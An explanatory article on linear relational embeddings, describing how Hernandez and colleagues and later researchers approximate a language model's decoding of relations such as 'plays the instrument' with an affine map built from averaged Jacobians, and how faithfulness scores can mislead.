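# Linear relational embeddings: affine approximations of how language models decode relations

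## Relations, hidden states and the idea of a relation as a matrix

A linear relational embedding (LRE) is an affine map, meaning a matrix plus a constant vector, that approximates how a language model gets from its representation of a subject to its representation of an answer. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a good model continues with "trumpet". The model uses many non-linear operations to reach that word, yet Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a single affine map gives the model's own answer for most subjects. For other relations they found no such map. The name comes from an older method by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2000 trained a small system to represent people as vectors and kinship relations as matrices.

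Each fact considered here is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) are two facts with the same relation. Artificial intelligence researchers have stored knowledge in triples since the 1950s because many simple statements fit the format. It is much less obvious how a neural network, which holds only numbers, should represent a triple, and surveys list more than 40 techniques.

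### From "Miles Davis" to "trumpet"

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" might become four tokens, one for each word. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets every position take in information from the positions before it, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a position after a given layer is called its hidden state.

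Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at "Miles" cannot contain anything about "Davis". The last token of the name is the first position where the hidden state can reflect the whole subject, so Hernandez and colleagues take the subject representation, s, from that position after a chosen layer.

The model, however, predicts the next word at the final position, "the". Attention carries information there from "Davis", and 2023 work by Mor Geva and colleagues suggests that particular attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) specialise in reading particular relations. The hidden state at "the" after the last layer is the object representation, o. The decoder head, the model's last step, turns o into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the prediction. If the object is several tokens long, the model uses o to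 predict only the first.

Earlier studies had found that the early and middle layers add facts about a subject to its representation, a process called enrichment. By about halfway through the model, s holds the facts needed to answer questions about Miles Davis, such as that he played the trumpet and that he was born in Alton, Illinois. Those studies had not described the computation that selects one of these facts.

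We can write that computation as a function, o = F(s, c), where c is the surrounding text that evokes the relation. When the relation is fixed, F takes one vector and returns another. The claim about LREs concerns the mathematical form of this function.

### Affine maps, Jacobians and singular values

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds a constant vector. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the constant is (1, −2). The input (1, 1) then goes to (2 + 1 + 1, 0 + 3 − 2) = (4, 1), and the input (0, 0) goes to the constant, (1, −2). An affine map is strictly linear only when the constant is zero, so "linear" is a slightly loose word for the maps in language models.

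Most functions are not affine, but a smooth function is approximately affine near any given point, and the Jacobian is the matrix of that approximation. Each entry is a partial derivative, the rate at which the row's output coordinate changes when only the column's input coordinate changes. For F(x, y) = (x², xy), the Jacobian has rows (2x, 0) and (y, x). At the point (3, 2), the function's value is (9, 6) and the rows are (6, 0) and (2, 3). If x moves from 3 to 3.1, the approximation gives (9.6, 6.2), and the true value is (9.61, 6.2). If x moves from 3 to 6, the approximation is less accurate, giving (27, 12) when the true value is (36, 12).

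An affine map has no such decay, because its Jacobian is the same at every point and equals the map's matrix. Hernandez and colleagues used this fact to look for an affine map inside a model by computing the Jacobian of F at a few subjects and testing whether the resulting matrix worked for others.

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1) has singular values 3 and 0.1. It turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that extends 3 units from the center along one axis and 0.1 along the other. Every matrix stretches its inputs in this way, with a rotation or reflection before and after. If a singular value is zero, the matrix flattens one direction, and inputs that differ only along that direction produce the same output. Very small singular values make a matrix hard to invert accurately. The inverse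 of the example matrix multiplies the second coordinate by 10, so an error of 0.05 in that coordinate of the output becomes an error of 0.5 in the recovered input.

### Relations as learned matrices

In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space* (2000), Paccanaro and Hinton represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a square matrix. To apply a relation R to a concept a, one multiplies the matrix by the vector, and the product Ra should be close to the vector for the right answer, b. The system learns the vectors and matrices together from only a list of triples, with arbitrary symbols for the people and the relations.

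Their first illustration uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", with the count returning to 0 after 9. One can solve this by hand by placing the digits 36 degrees apart around a circle and representing "+3" as a matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. This matrix moves the digit 4 from 144 degrees to 252 degrees, the position of 7. It also takes 9 to 2. Trained on 70 of the 90 possible triples, the method found a solution of the same kind and completed all 90, but it put the digits in a different order. In the learned solution, "+1" is a rotation of about −108 degrees and "+3" is one of about 36, so neighbours on the circle differ by 3.

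Getting a system to learn this takes some care. The obvious goal is to make the squared distance between Ra and b small for every triple, but a system can reach that goal by shrinking every vector and matrix to zero, at which point all distances vanish and so does all information. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore rewarded the system for landing closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones. They treated Ra as a noisy copy of one of the known concept vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and maximised the probability that it is a copy of b. With Gaussian noise of variance 1/2 in each dimension, the score for one triple is

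log [ exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖Ra − vᵢ‖²) ]

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and the sum runs over all the concepts. The numerator grows as Ra approaches b. The denominator penalises closeness to everything else, and it is what keeps the vectors apart. The total objective adds up these scores over the training triples. When a question has several right answers, each triple's score is divided by their number, so that the ideal solution gives them equal probability.

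The main test was a task Hinton devised in 1986. It has two families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same tree. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) give 112 triples. The method could learn all 112 with vectors of only three dimensions. When Paccanaro and Hinton held 12 triples out of training, it completed those correctly too. In one case they removed both triples that name the aunts of a boy called Colin, and the method still identified the aunts, Jennifer and Margaret. It could do this only by inferring from the other triples what "aunt" means and where all three people belong in the tree.

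A companion report, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000), lists each person's distance from the product of the matrix "aunt" and the vector "Colin", in a solution trained on all the facts. Jennifer is closest at 1.61 and Margaret is next at 1.65, followed by Emma at 3.06. Under the formula above, Jennifer gets about 54 per cent of the probability and Margaret about 46, with roughly a tenth of one per cent left for the other 22 people.

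Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), improved the results further by gradually weakening the denominator during training. The denominator matters most at the start, when all the vectors could collapse to zero. Once they have spread out, the plain squared distance can serve as the objective. With this change, the system generally completed all 112 triples even when 28 of them were held out of training. By comparison, Paccanaro, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data* (2002), reports that Hinton's 1986 network and one by O'Reilly (1996) typically made one or two errors with only four triples held out.

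The learned vectors are also partly interpretable. In the three-dimensional solution that Paccanaro describes, one component corresponds closely to a person's generation and another to nationality, though no one had supplied either feature. Such features let the method generalise, because "mother" can be a single matrix that makes the same change to everyone's features, such as moving the generation up by one. The method makes mistakes when a relation depends on something other than features. On a real family tree with 49 people and 644 triples, most of the errors came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes a man his own brother, a conclusion that nothing in the training data ruled out.

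By Paccanaro's own account, the mere existence of a linear solution shows little. He states a theorem that some choice of vectors and matrices satisfies any set of triples, given enough dimensions. The theorem covers relations between two things. A linear map can fail when two inputs must be joined into one vector, as for a function such as exclusive-or. The family-tree result is informative because the method worked with only three dimensions and completed the held-out facts correctly. A language model is a harder case for the idea in one respect, because training on text has already fixed its vectors by the time anyone looks for a matrix.

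### Relations as offsets

Research on word vectors arrived at a simpler picture, in which a relation is a single vector b and the object is s + b. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined word vectors learned by a neural language model and found that each relation had its own offset, a fixed difference between the vectors of the two words in a pair. The standard example appears in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to "queen". The search usually excludes the three query words.

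An offset adds the same vector b to every subject vector s, so it preserves all the differences between subjects. This is a problem for a relation like "plays the instrument", where many subjects share an object. If s + b had to equal the same vector for every trumpeter, they would all need the same s, even though they differ in other ways, such as birthplace. A matrix can remove the directions in which two trumpeters differ and keep the one that separates trumpeters from tuba players. The offset's limitation matters less in practice, because s + b only has to be nearer to "trumpet" than to any other word, so moderate differences between subjects do no harm.

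The same problem arises in knowledge graphs, which are databases of triples. TransE, a widely used method, learns vectors such that the subject vector plus the relation vector is close to the object vector. *Runtime Performances Benchmark for Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2020) lists many-to-one and one-to-many relations among those TransE cannot handle correctly. *Knowledge Representation Learning* (2018) gives a one-to-many example in which the United States has both Barack Obama and George W. Bush as presidents, and TransE assigns the two men the same vector. A matrix doesn't solve this problem, because it still gives one output for each input. Paccanaro and Hinton encountered the same problem, and for one-to-many relations they never let the denominator of their objective disappear completely.

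Offsets and matrices had similar accuracy when Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, compared them on word vectors. The test covered 14 kinds of word pair, from capitals and countries to verbs and their past tenses. On average, offsets gave the right word in 78.2 per cent of cases, matrices in 79.8 per cent, and matrices restricted to rotations and reflections in 76.1 per cent. Unrestricted matrices had their largest gain over offsets on countries and their currencies, with 46.7 per cent against 26.7, but offsets were more accurate on plural verbs, with 80.0 per cent against 73.3.

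These figures are weaker evidence about matrices than they seem, because Ethayarajh fitted each matrix to the relation's average offset rather than to the word pairs themselves. He shifted 2,000 random words by that offset and found the matrix that best reproduced the shift. He had good reason to do this, because a matrix has far more adjustable numbers than a list of word pairs can determine, and one fitted to a short list would reproduce the list but fail on new words. But a matrix fitted to copy an offset is unlikely to capture anything about the relation that the offset misses.

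An affine map, R(s) = Ws + b, covers both traditions. It reduces to Paccanaro and Hinton's matrix when b is zero, and to the offset when W is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues applied this general form to GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, and to two other models. These models had been trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to represent relations as matrices. The question was whether such a model nonetheless contains, for a relation such as "plays the instrument", one matrix and one constant vector that map every musician to the right instrument.

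## Estimating the affine map from the model's Jacobian

Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b from the model's derivatives at eight subjects per relation, instead of fitting them to paired representations of many musicians and their instruments. They then corrected the result with one number, the slope factor, which they chose by experiment.

As with word vectors, a short list of subject-object pairs is not enough to determine the matrix. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so W has almost 17 million entries, but eight pairs supply only 32,768 output numbers. The Jacobian at a single subject gives an estimate of every entry.

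### The expansion around one subject

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s₀ be the hidden state at "Davis" after the chosen layer. If we change s₀ slightly and rerun the remaining layers, the final hidden state at "the" also changes slightly. The Jacobian J contains the rates of change of this final state with respect to s₀. The change can reach "the" directly, when "the" attends to "Davis", or indirectly, for example when "plays" attends to "Davis" and "the" then attends to "plays". J sums the effects of all these routes.

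The first-order Taylor approximation of F around s₀ is

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀)

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms that do not involve s gives

F(s, c) ≈ Js + [F(s₀, c) − Js₀]

This is an affine map with W = J and b = F(s₀, c) − Js₀. In the earlier example, (x², xy) at the point (3, 2), the Jacobian has rows (6, 0) and (2, 3), so Js₀ = (18, 12) and b = (9 − 18, 6 − 12) = (−9, −6). The map then sends (3.1, 2) to (18.6 − 9, 12.2 − 6) = (9.6, 6.2), the same approximation as before.

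The constant b is the approximation's output for an input of zero. No real subject has a hidden state of zero, so b need not resemble the representation of any answer.

The map reproduces the model's output exactly at s₀, because Js₀ cancels, so its success on Miles Davis is not evidence that the relation is affine. Testing that requires applying the map to musicians whose derivatives were not used to estimate it, such as Carol Jantsch.

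### Averaging over eight subjects

A Jacobian computed at Miles Davis reflects both the relation and peculiarities of Miles Davis. Hernandez and colleagues reduce the second part by averaging over n subjects:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian at subject sᵢ in its prompt cᵢ. They use n = 8 examples, and each serves once as the subject, preceded by the other seven as completed statements. The prompt for Miles Davis contains seven statements such as "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba" and ends with "Miles Davis plays the". Without these statements, the model might predict "blues" or "part" next, and the Jacobian would then not describe the step from musician to instrument. To reduce the effect of which examples are chosen, they repeat the procedure 24 times with different random sets of eight and report the average.

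Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, estimated LREs for OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They put eight completed examples in the prompt and computed the Jacobians at eight other subjects.

Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples because that was the most they could fit on one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. For most relations, the results had begun to level off after five. The wording of the prompt also mattered little. For capital cities, four templates gave faithfulness between 0.84 and 0.87, where faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token. Maps estimated from prompts with examples gave similar results on hidden states taken from a prompt that contained only the subject's name. This would make sense if the model adds much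 the same information to a name's hidden state whatever question follows.

To justify the averaging, Hernandez and colleagues write the model's step as an affine map plus an error:

F(s, c) = b + Ws + ε(s)

They assume that ε(s) and its derivative are both zero on average over subjects. The derivative of the right-hand side is W plus the derivative of the error, so under this assumption the average Jacobian is W and the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is not systematically too large or too small.

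The guarantee is weaker than it appears because both conditions hold automatically for any smooth function, however curved, if W is defined as the average derivative and b as the constant that makes the average error zero. The conditions are a real assumption only if W has an independent meaning, such as the matrix that best predicts the outputs for new subjects. In that case, the assumption fails whenever F is systematically flatter near the subjects than between them. It can also fail when the model treats groups of subjects differently. For example, if famous musicians needed one matrix and obscure musicians another, the average of the two might fit neither group.

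Estimating the constant b requires a further condition. At the points 1 and 3, the function x² has values 1 and 9 and slopes 2 and 6. The average slope is 4, and the line 4x − 3 passes through both points. But the formula for b averages 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 and 9 − 6 × 3 = −9, which gives −5. The resulting line, 4x − 5, is too low by 2 at both points. This happens because the slope is larger where x is larger. Using the average slope at both points would give −3 each time. Hernandez and colleagues use the shared W at this step of their justification, but their estimate uses each subject's own Jacobian, so their two stated conditions do not rule out this error.

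### Why a deep network can be nearly affine

A dozen or more non-linear layers can act like one matrix partly because the map begins only after enrichment, when much of the non-linear work is over. The connection between the letters of a musician's name and the instrument they play is arbitrary, so the model has to look it up. In the account of factual recall that Rohweder and colleagues summarise, this lookup happens during enrichment, so F performs the simpler step of selecting and copying information that is already there.

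Copying by an attention head is linear if the head's attention weights stay fixed. A head computes a positive weight for each earlier position, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix V, which is the same for every input, and takes the weighted sum of the results. If a is the weight on "Davis" and s is the subject representation, the subject contributes aVs to the final position, ignoring normalisation for now. If a is 0.8 for every musician, this contribution is always s multiplied by the same matrix, 0.8V.

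The attention weights vary with the input, because the model computes each one by comparing a vector from the final position with a vector from the position being attended to. The weight on "Davis" therefore depends partly on s. Suppose Vs has one coordinate and its value goes from 1 to 2. With a constant weight of 0.5, the contribution doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the weight also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the contribution goes from 0.5 to 1.6, and no single matrix gives both results. So a head will be close to linear for a relation if its attention weight on the subject is about the same for every subject.

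Layer normalisation is a second departure from linearity. Before attention, the model subtracts the mean from a hidden state's entries, divides them by their standard deviation, and multiplies them by fixed gains learned in training. Doubling the hidden state has almost no effect on the result, whereas a linear map would double its output. The step can still be nearly linear across subjects whose hidden states have about the same standard deviation, since the model then divides them all by about the same number.

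Later multi-layer perceptrons also transform what the heads have copied. Each unit applies a non-linear function to its input, and its effect is close to linear only if the inputs for all the subjects fall on roughly the same part of that function's curve. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which helps the affine approximation because the copied vector also has a direct path to the end of the model. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) presents a variant that takes the object representation from a layer before the last, which leaves out some of the later non-linear steps. The variant also handles objects of more than one token.

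A linear map can reproduce a model's output exactly, but each input needs a different map. James Golden describes such a method in a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, and reports applying it to Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. He treats certain non-linear components as constants when he computes the derivative, and the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output for the prompt he computed them for. For example, if we write x² as x times x and hold one factor constant at 3, we get the linear map 3x, which gives exactly 9 at x = 3. At x = 4, 3x gives 12 instead of 16, so we need the map 4x.

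An exact map of this kind exists whether or not the model represents a relation in a simple way. The claim about LREs is less precise for any one prompt but broader, because the same W and b must work for subjects not used to estimate them.

### The slope factor

The averaged Jacobian has a consistent fault. It predicts that the output changes less from one subject to another than it really does. Hernandez and colleagues compensate by multiplying W by a slope factor β, usually greater than 1:

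LRE(s) = βWs + b

They measured the fault by comparing pairs of subjects. The estimated change in output between s₁ and s₂ is W(s₂ − s₁), and the true change is F(s₂) − F(s₁). By the fundamental theorem of line integrals, the true change is also what one gets by adding up the effects of the Jacobian at every point on the straight path from s₁ to s₂. If the true change is larger than the estimate, the Jacobian along the path must have a stronger effect, on average, than the Jacobians at the subjects themselves. The ratio they report is

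‖F(s₂) − F(s₁)‖ / uᵀW(s₂ − s₁)

where u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the true change, and uᵀ picks out the part of the estimate that lies in that direction. A ratio of 1 would mean that W has the right slope. The average was 2.5 for the sport an athlete plays, 3.1 for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for the birthplaces the model associates with first names. These are only four of the 47 relations, and the ratio varied from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 1 for three of the four.

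The S-shaped function tanh shows how this can happen. It is nearly flat at −2 and 2, with a slope of 0.07 at both points, but between them it rises from −0.96 to 0.96, an average slope of 0.48. Measuring the slope only at the two ends would underestimate the rise by a factor of almost seven, and measuring it at more points close to −2 and 2 would not help. A language model might behave similarly if small changes to the representation of a trumpeter barely affect the answer "trumpet", and the answer shifts only partway to the representation of a pianist. In this case, the error's derivative also does not average to zero around the line that best joins the outputs.

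Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalisation, which hides changes of scale both when the model reads s and when it decodes o. They conclude that the Jacobian may get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. A simplified normalisation that only divides a vector by its length can make the Jacobian underestimate the change. Take two subjects at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have length 1, so normalisation doesn't change them, and the true change from the first to the second is (−1, 1). At (1, 0) the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), because lengthening the vector doesn't affect the output. At (0, 1) the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0). The average Jacobian halves every vector, so it predicts a change of (−0.5, 0.5).

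The size of this effect depends on how the subjects are arranged. With eight subjects at right angles to one another, the same calculation predicts seven eighths of the true change, a much smaller error. A single normalisation step therefore may not explain ratios of 2.5 to 4.3, though a transformer normalises at every layer and the errors may compound. Flat regions like those of tanh could well contribute too. The measurements show that the estimated slope is too small for these relations, but not how much each possible cause contributes.

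In GPT-J, the correction raised mean faithfulness across the relations from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.54 at β = 1.5. Faithfulness was 0.59 at both β = 2 and β = 2.25, so the exact value is not critical, but it had fallen to 0.52 by β = 5. In a small replication of Hernandez and colleagues' work with GPT-2, a β above 1 also improved faithfulness.

Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 for GPT-J because their two measures of success, faithfulness and causality, agreed best at that value. Causality is the share of edits computed from the map that change the model's answer as intended. The correlation between the two measures across relations was 0.58 at β = 1 and 0.84 at β = 2.25. The researchers did not derive β from the measured ratios, and 2.25 is lower than all four of them. It may be lower because the ratio covers only the direction of the true change. W(s₂ − s₁) may also have components in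 wrong directions, and a larger β magnifies those too.

The edits by Hernandez and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the idea that β corrects the slope. If the model's true slope is β times W, the change in s needed to reach a new object should be smaller by a factor of β. They derived this factor but left it out because they found that edits needed to be larger to work well. Edits may need extra strength for other reasons, since each acts on the model through an approximate inverse at one position. Still, β is better understood as a setting that improves predictions than as a measured property of the model.

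### How a steeper slope changes the answer

β can change which token comes first because it multiplies only the part of the output that depends on the subject. Multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change which token comes first. As an invented example, suppose that the model's output, averaged over the reference subjects, gives these scores to three instruments, and that the difference between a new subject and the references adds the amounts in the second column.

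| Instrument | Average score | Added by the subject's difference | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| guitar | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| trumpet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.325 |

At β = 1 the map predicts "piano", although the new subject's representation clearly points towards "trumpet". The average over the references scores "piano" higher by more than the subject's difference from them can offset. At β = 2.25 the map predicts "trumpet". The prediction changes at β = 1.33, where both instruments score 0.87.

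Rohweder and colleagues give the same explanation for real LREs. They call the average output over the reference subjects the shared anchor. They say that without rescaling this anchor dominates, so the map gives much the same object for every subject.

The example follows their formula, which differs from the one in the 2023 paper. Rohweder and colleagues multiply the Jacobian by β inside the constant as well:

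b_β = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ]

Substituting this into βWs + b_β and rearranging gives

mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

so β stretches only the difference between the new subject and the references. Hernandez and colleagues leave b as it was at β = 1. The outputs of the two formulas then differ by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. This vector is the same for every subject, and it disappears when β = 1.

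A constant difference can still change the prediction. In the invented example, suppose that the mean of Jᵢsᵢ adds 0.6 to the score for piano, 0.1 to guitar and nothing to trumpet. At β = 2.25, the 2023 formula adds 1.25 times these amounts to the totals in the table. Piano then scores 1.525, guitar 0.725 and trumpet 1.325, so the prediction returns to "piano" with the same W and β. Different numbers could just as easily favour the right answer.

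With a single reference subject, the rescaled constant reproduces the model's output at that subject for any β, as a Taylor approximation should, while the unscaled constant does so only when β = 1 or Js₀ = 0. This advantage does not show which formula predicts new subjects better, because β is set experimentally in both.

The two groups also chose β differently. Hernandez and colleagues state that they fixed one value per model, and they chose the layer separately for each relation. Rohweder and colleagues chose both for each relation, from six layers and six values of β (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5), although they describe this as following the 2023 protocol.

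Choosing the best of 36 combinations for each relation makes a high score more likely. Rohweder and colleagues chose using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness, and they acknowledge that their figures are therefore not a test on held-out data. Part of any difference between their scores and the 2023 scores could come from the formula and the tuning rather than the language models.

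Software may follow neither convention. The *Lre* documentation page for the linear_relational library lists a weight, a bias, and the subject and object layers among the parts of an LRE, but no slope factor. A user who wants a steeper slope has to scale the weight and then decide how to handle the bias.

### The cost of a Jacobian

Computing a full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because the usual algorithm produces one row at a time. Programs that train neural networks work backwards from an output to find how it depends on every input. One such backward pass yields a vector–Jacobian product, vᵀJ, for a chosen v. If v has a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the product is one row of J. The documentation of MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, demonstrates this method on a matrix with 16 rows and describes computing the rows in a simple loop as inefficient. MindSpore's built-in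 function is faster because it processes the rows in batches, but it still has to compute every row.

For GPT-J, each Jacobian has 4,096 rows, so estimating the map from eight subjects requires 32,768 products for one relation at one layer. After that, applying the map to another subject takes one multiplication by the stored matrix, and trying another value of β takes almost no extra computation.

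Predicting an object requires only Ws, the mean of the eight vectors Jᵢs, so the matrix itself is often unnecessary. Rohweder and colleagues compute Jacobian–vector products of this kind for their own readout without constructing J. They use a technique from 1994 that requires a small, constant number of forward and backward passes. An ordinary backward pass first computes Jᵀv for an arbitrary v. The result is linear in v, so its dot product with s is also linear in v, and differentiating that dot product with respect to v gives Js exactly.

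Which method takes less compute depends on the number of subjects. Testing m subjects against eight references takes 8m Jacobian–vector products, while computing the full matrices takes 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 vector–Jacobian products. The largest relation in the 2023 dataset has 994 subjects, so it would need 7,952 Jacobian–vector products. Each takes somewhat more compute than a single backward pass, but the total is likely to be smaller than for the full matrices. With many thousands of subjects, storing the full matrices would be the better choice.

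The full matrix is also convenient for editing, because Hernandez and colleagues compute an edit using an approximate inverse of W based on its largest singular values. It is not strictly necessary, because numerical methods can estimate those values from repeated products with J and its transpose.

One can also train a linear map on the model's outputs instead of estimating it from derivatives. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, a 2026 study, does this with a probe that compares whole probability distributions over the next token. It describes the LRE's Jacobian approximations as "crude" and presents the probe as more efficient. However, a trained probe needs enough examples to determine its parameters, while the Jacobian method can work from a handful of subjects because it also uses the model's weights.

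## How agreement with the model is scored, and what the score can miss

To measure faithfulness, we check for each subject whether the map and the model agree. For Miles Davis, we apply the map to the subject representation and pass the result through the decoder head. If "trumpet" gets the highest score there, and also in the model's own output for "Miles Davis plays the", Miles Davis counts as a match. Over m subjects,

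faithfulness = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[ argmaxₜ D(LRE(sⱼ))ₜ = argmaxₜ D(F(sⱼ, cⱼ))ₜ ]

where D is the decoder head, argmaxₜ picks the token t with the highest score, and 1[ ] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The score compares the map's output with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. If a model wrongly completes "Carol Jantsch plays the" with "trombone", a map that gives "trombone" is faithful for her, and a map that gives the correct answer, "tuba", is not. This is the right comparison for a claim about how the model reaches its answers, including its wrong ones.

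*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness differently, as the share of subjects for which the map gives the first token of the true object. Under this definition, maps estimated from eight examples had a mean faithfulness of 0.41 on the 2023 relations. The 2023 mean for GPT-J was 0.59, but the gap is not a failed replication, because a map that reproduces the model's mistakes scores lower under the newer definition.

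Both definitions compare only the most probable token, so a map whose top token is "trumpet" at 30 per cent matches a model that gives "trumpet" 95 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that future work could compare the whole distribution over candidate objects. The probe in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. A smaller change is to give partial credit when the right token ranks below first. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports the right token's mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

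### The 47 relations

Most of this research uses the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled for their 2023 paper. It has four groups of relations.

| Group | Relations | Subject–object pairs | Pairs GPT-J gets right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | the instrument a person plays |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | the outside color of a fruit |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | the antonym of an adjective |
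| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | the gender associated with an occupation |

The dataset has 11,089 subject-object pairs, of which GPT-J gets about half right. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other 20 come from a dataset called CounterFact. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the remaining three groups themselves. In the bias group, the answer counted as correct is a stereotype, such as "man" for "doctor".

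They scored each model only on the pairs it gets right, so the model's answer matches the dataset's, and the scores cover only facts the model can recall. For GPT-J, this leaves about 183 of the 994 pairs of famous people and their mothers. Rohweder and colleagues scored every subject, so their figures for OLMo-3-7B include cases where the map and the model agree on a wrong answer.

The dataset gives one object per subject, although a fruit can have several colors. Hernandez and colleagues list this as a limitation but argue that it doesn't affect their results, since they compare the map's output with the object the model predicts. It still affects which subjects are tested. If the dataset has "red" for apples and the model answers "green", the filter removes apples from the test even though the answer is reasonable.

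The relations also range in size from 19 pairs to 994, yet each counts equally in the overall mean. The smallest covers 19 presidents. Eight are used as examples, which leaves at most 11 for scoring, so each is worth at least nine percentage points. Averaging over 24 random draws of the examples steadies the score, but all the draws come from the same 19 presidents. The draw can also change which subjects qualify for scoring, because the examples in the prompt affect what the model gets right. For the position an athlete plays, GPT-J was right about 243 subjects on average, with a standard deviation of 94 across draws.

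Hernandez and colleagues note that the dataset has almost nothing on numerical or physical relations, and nothing on logical inference or questions that chain several facts, such as the capital of the country where someone was born. The mean score over these 47 relations is therefore not an estimate for relations in general.

### What a map could score by guessing

A faithfulness score of 0.6 is far above chance if there are 30 equally common answers, but only slightly above it if there are two. Hernandez and colleagues therefore plot the accuracy of random guessing beside each relation's faithfulness, and the LRE does better than guessing on most relations. However, random guessing is a low baseline when one answer is much more common than the rest. The dataset has 30 native languages, so a uniform random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time. But in a subset of 100 people that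 Rohweder and colleagues examined, OLMo-3-7B answered "French" for 65, so a map that always returned "French" would have a faithfulness of 0.65 on that subset.

An LRE whose slope factor is too low can give the same answer regardless of the subject. A useful baseline is therefore the score for always giving the model's most common answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed this baseline for 28 relations in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. It averaged about 0.20, while the paper's affine maps scored between 0.53 and 0.56. Those maps were fitted by regression instead of computed from Jacobians, so the result doesn't carry over exactly to the 2023 maps. Still, it is good evidence that repeating a common answer does not explain most of the agreement.

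An average score can hide relations where always giving the most common answer would do as well as the map or better. Christ and colleagues trained a compressed set of maps for 79 relations and tested them on unseen subjects. The maps did better than the most common answer on 49 relations, equally well on eight, and worse on 22. Scores need particular care when a relation has very few possible answers. Several of the bias relations have only two, so a map can often match the model on them without extracting much about the subject.

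### Only the first token counts

The object representation predicts one token, so a match on the first token counts as a match on the whole object. Hernandez and colleagues warn that this inflates the score when objects begin alike, as universities often do. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B's top token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. A map that returned "University" for everyone would therefore score 54/91, or 0.59, which is the faithfulness they report for their LRE on this relation. Their LRE may have done more than repeat one word, but the score is not evidence that it did.

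For most relations the problem is small, but for some it is severe. In GPT-J's vocabulary, the number of different first tokens is on average 93 per cent of the number of different objects. But the 968 different fathers in the dataset have only 400 different first tokens, because the first token of a person's name is often a common first name. Rohweder and colleagues find that in 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share a first token with another object. The share is 61 per cent for mothers, 58 for fathers and 45 for universities. The filter has the same weakness, because it treats a model that answers "John" as knowing that someone's father is John Smith.

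Counting shared first tokens compares objects only with one another, so it misses cases where an object shares its first token with its subject. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of the other relations and found that the map for "first letter of a word" worked well on superlatives. They think this is probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. If a tokeniser splits "meanest" into "mean" and "est", a map can score a match by returning the adjective it started with. The 79 superlatives in the dataset have 77 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, so this relation looks almost perfect by the count of shared tokens.

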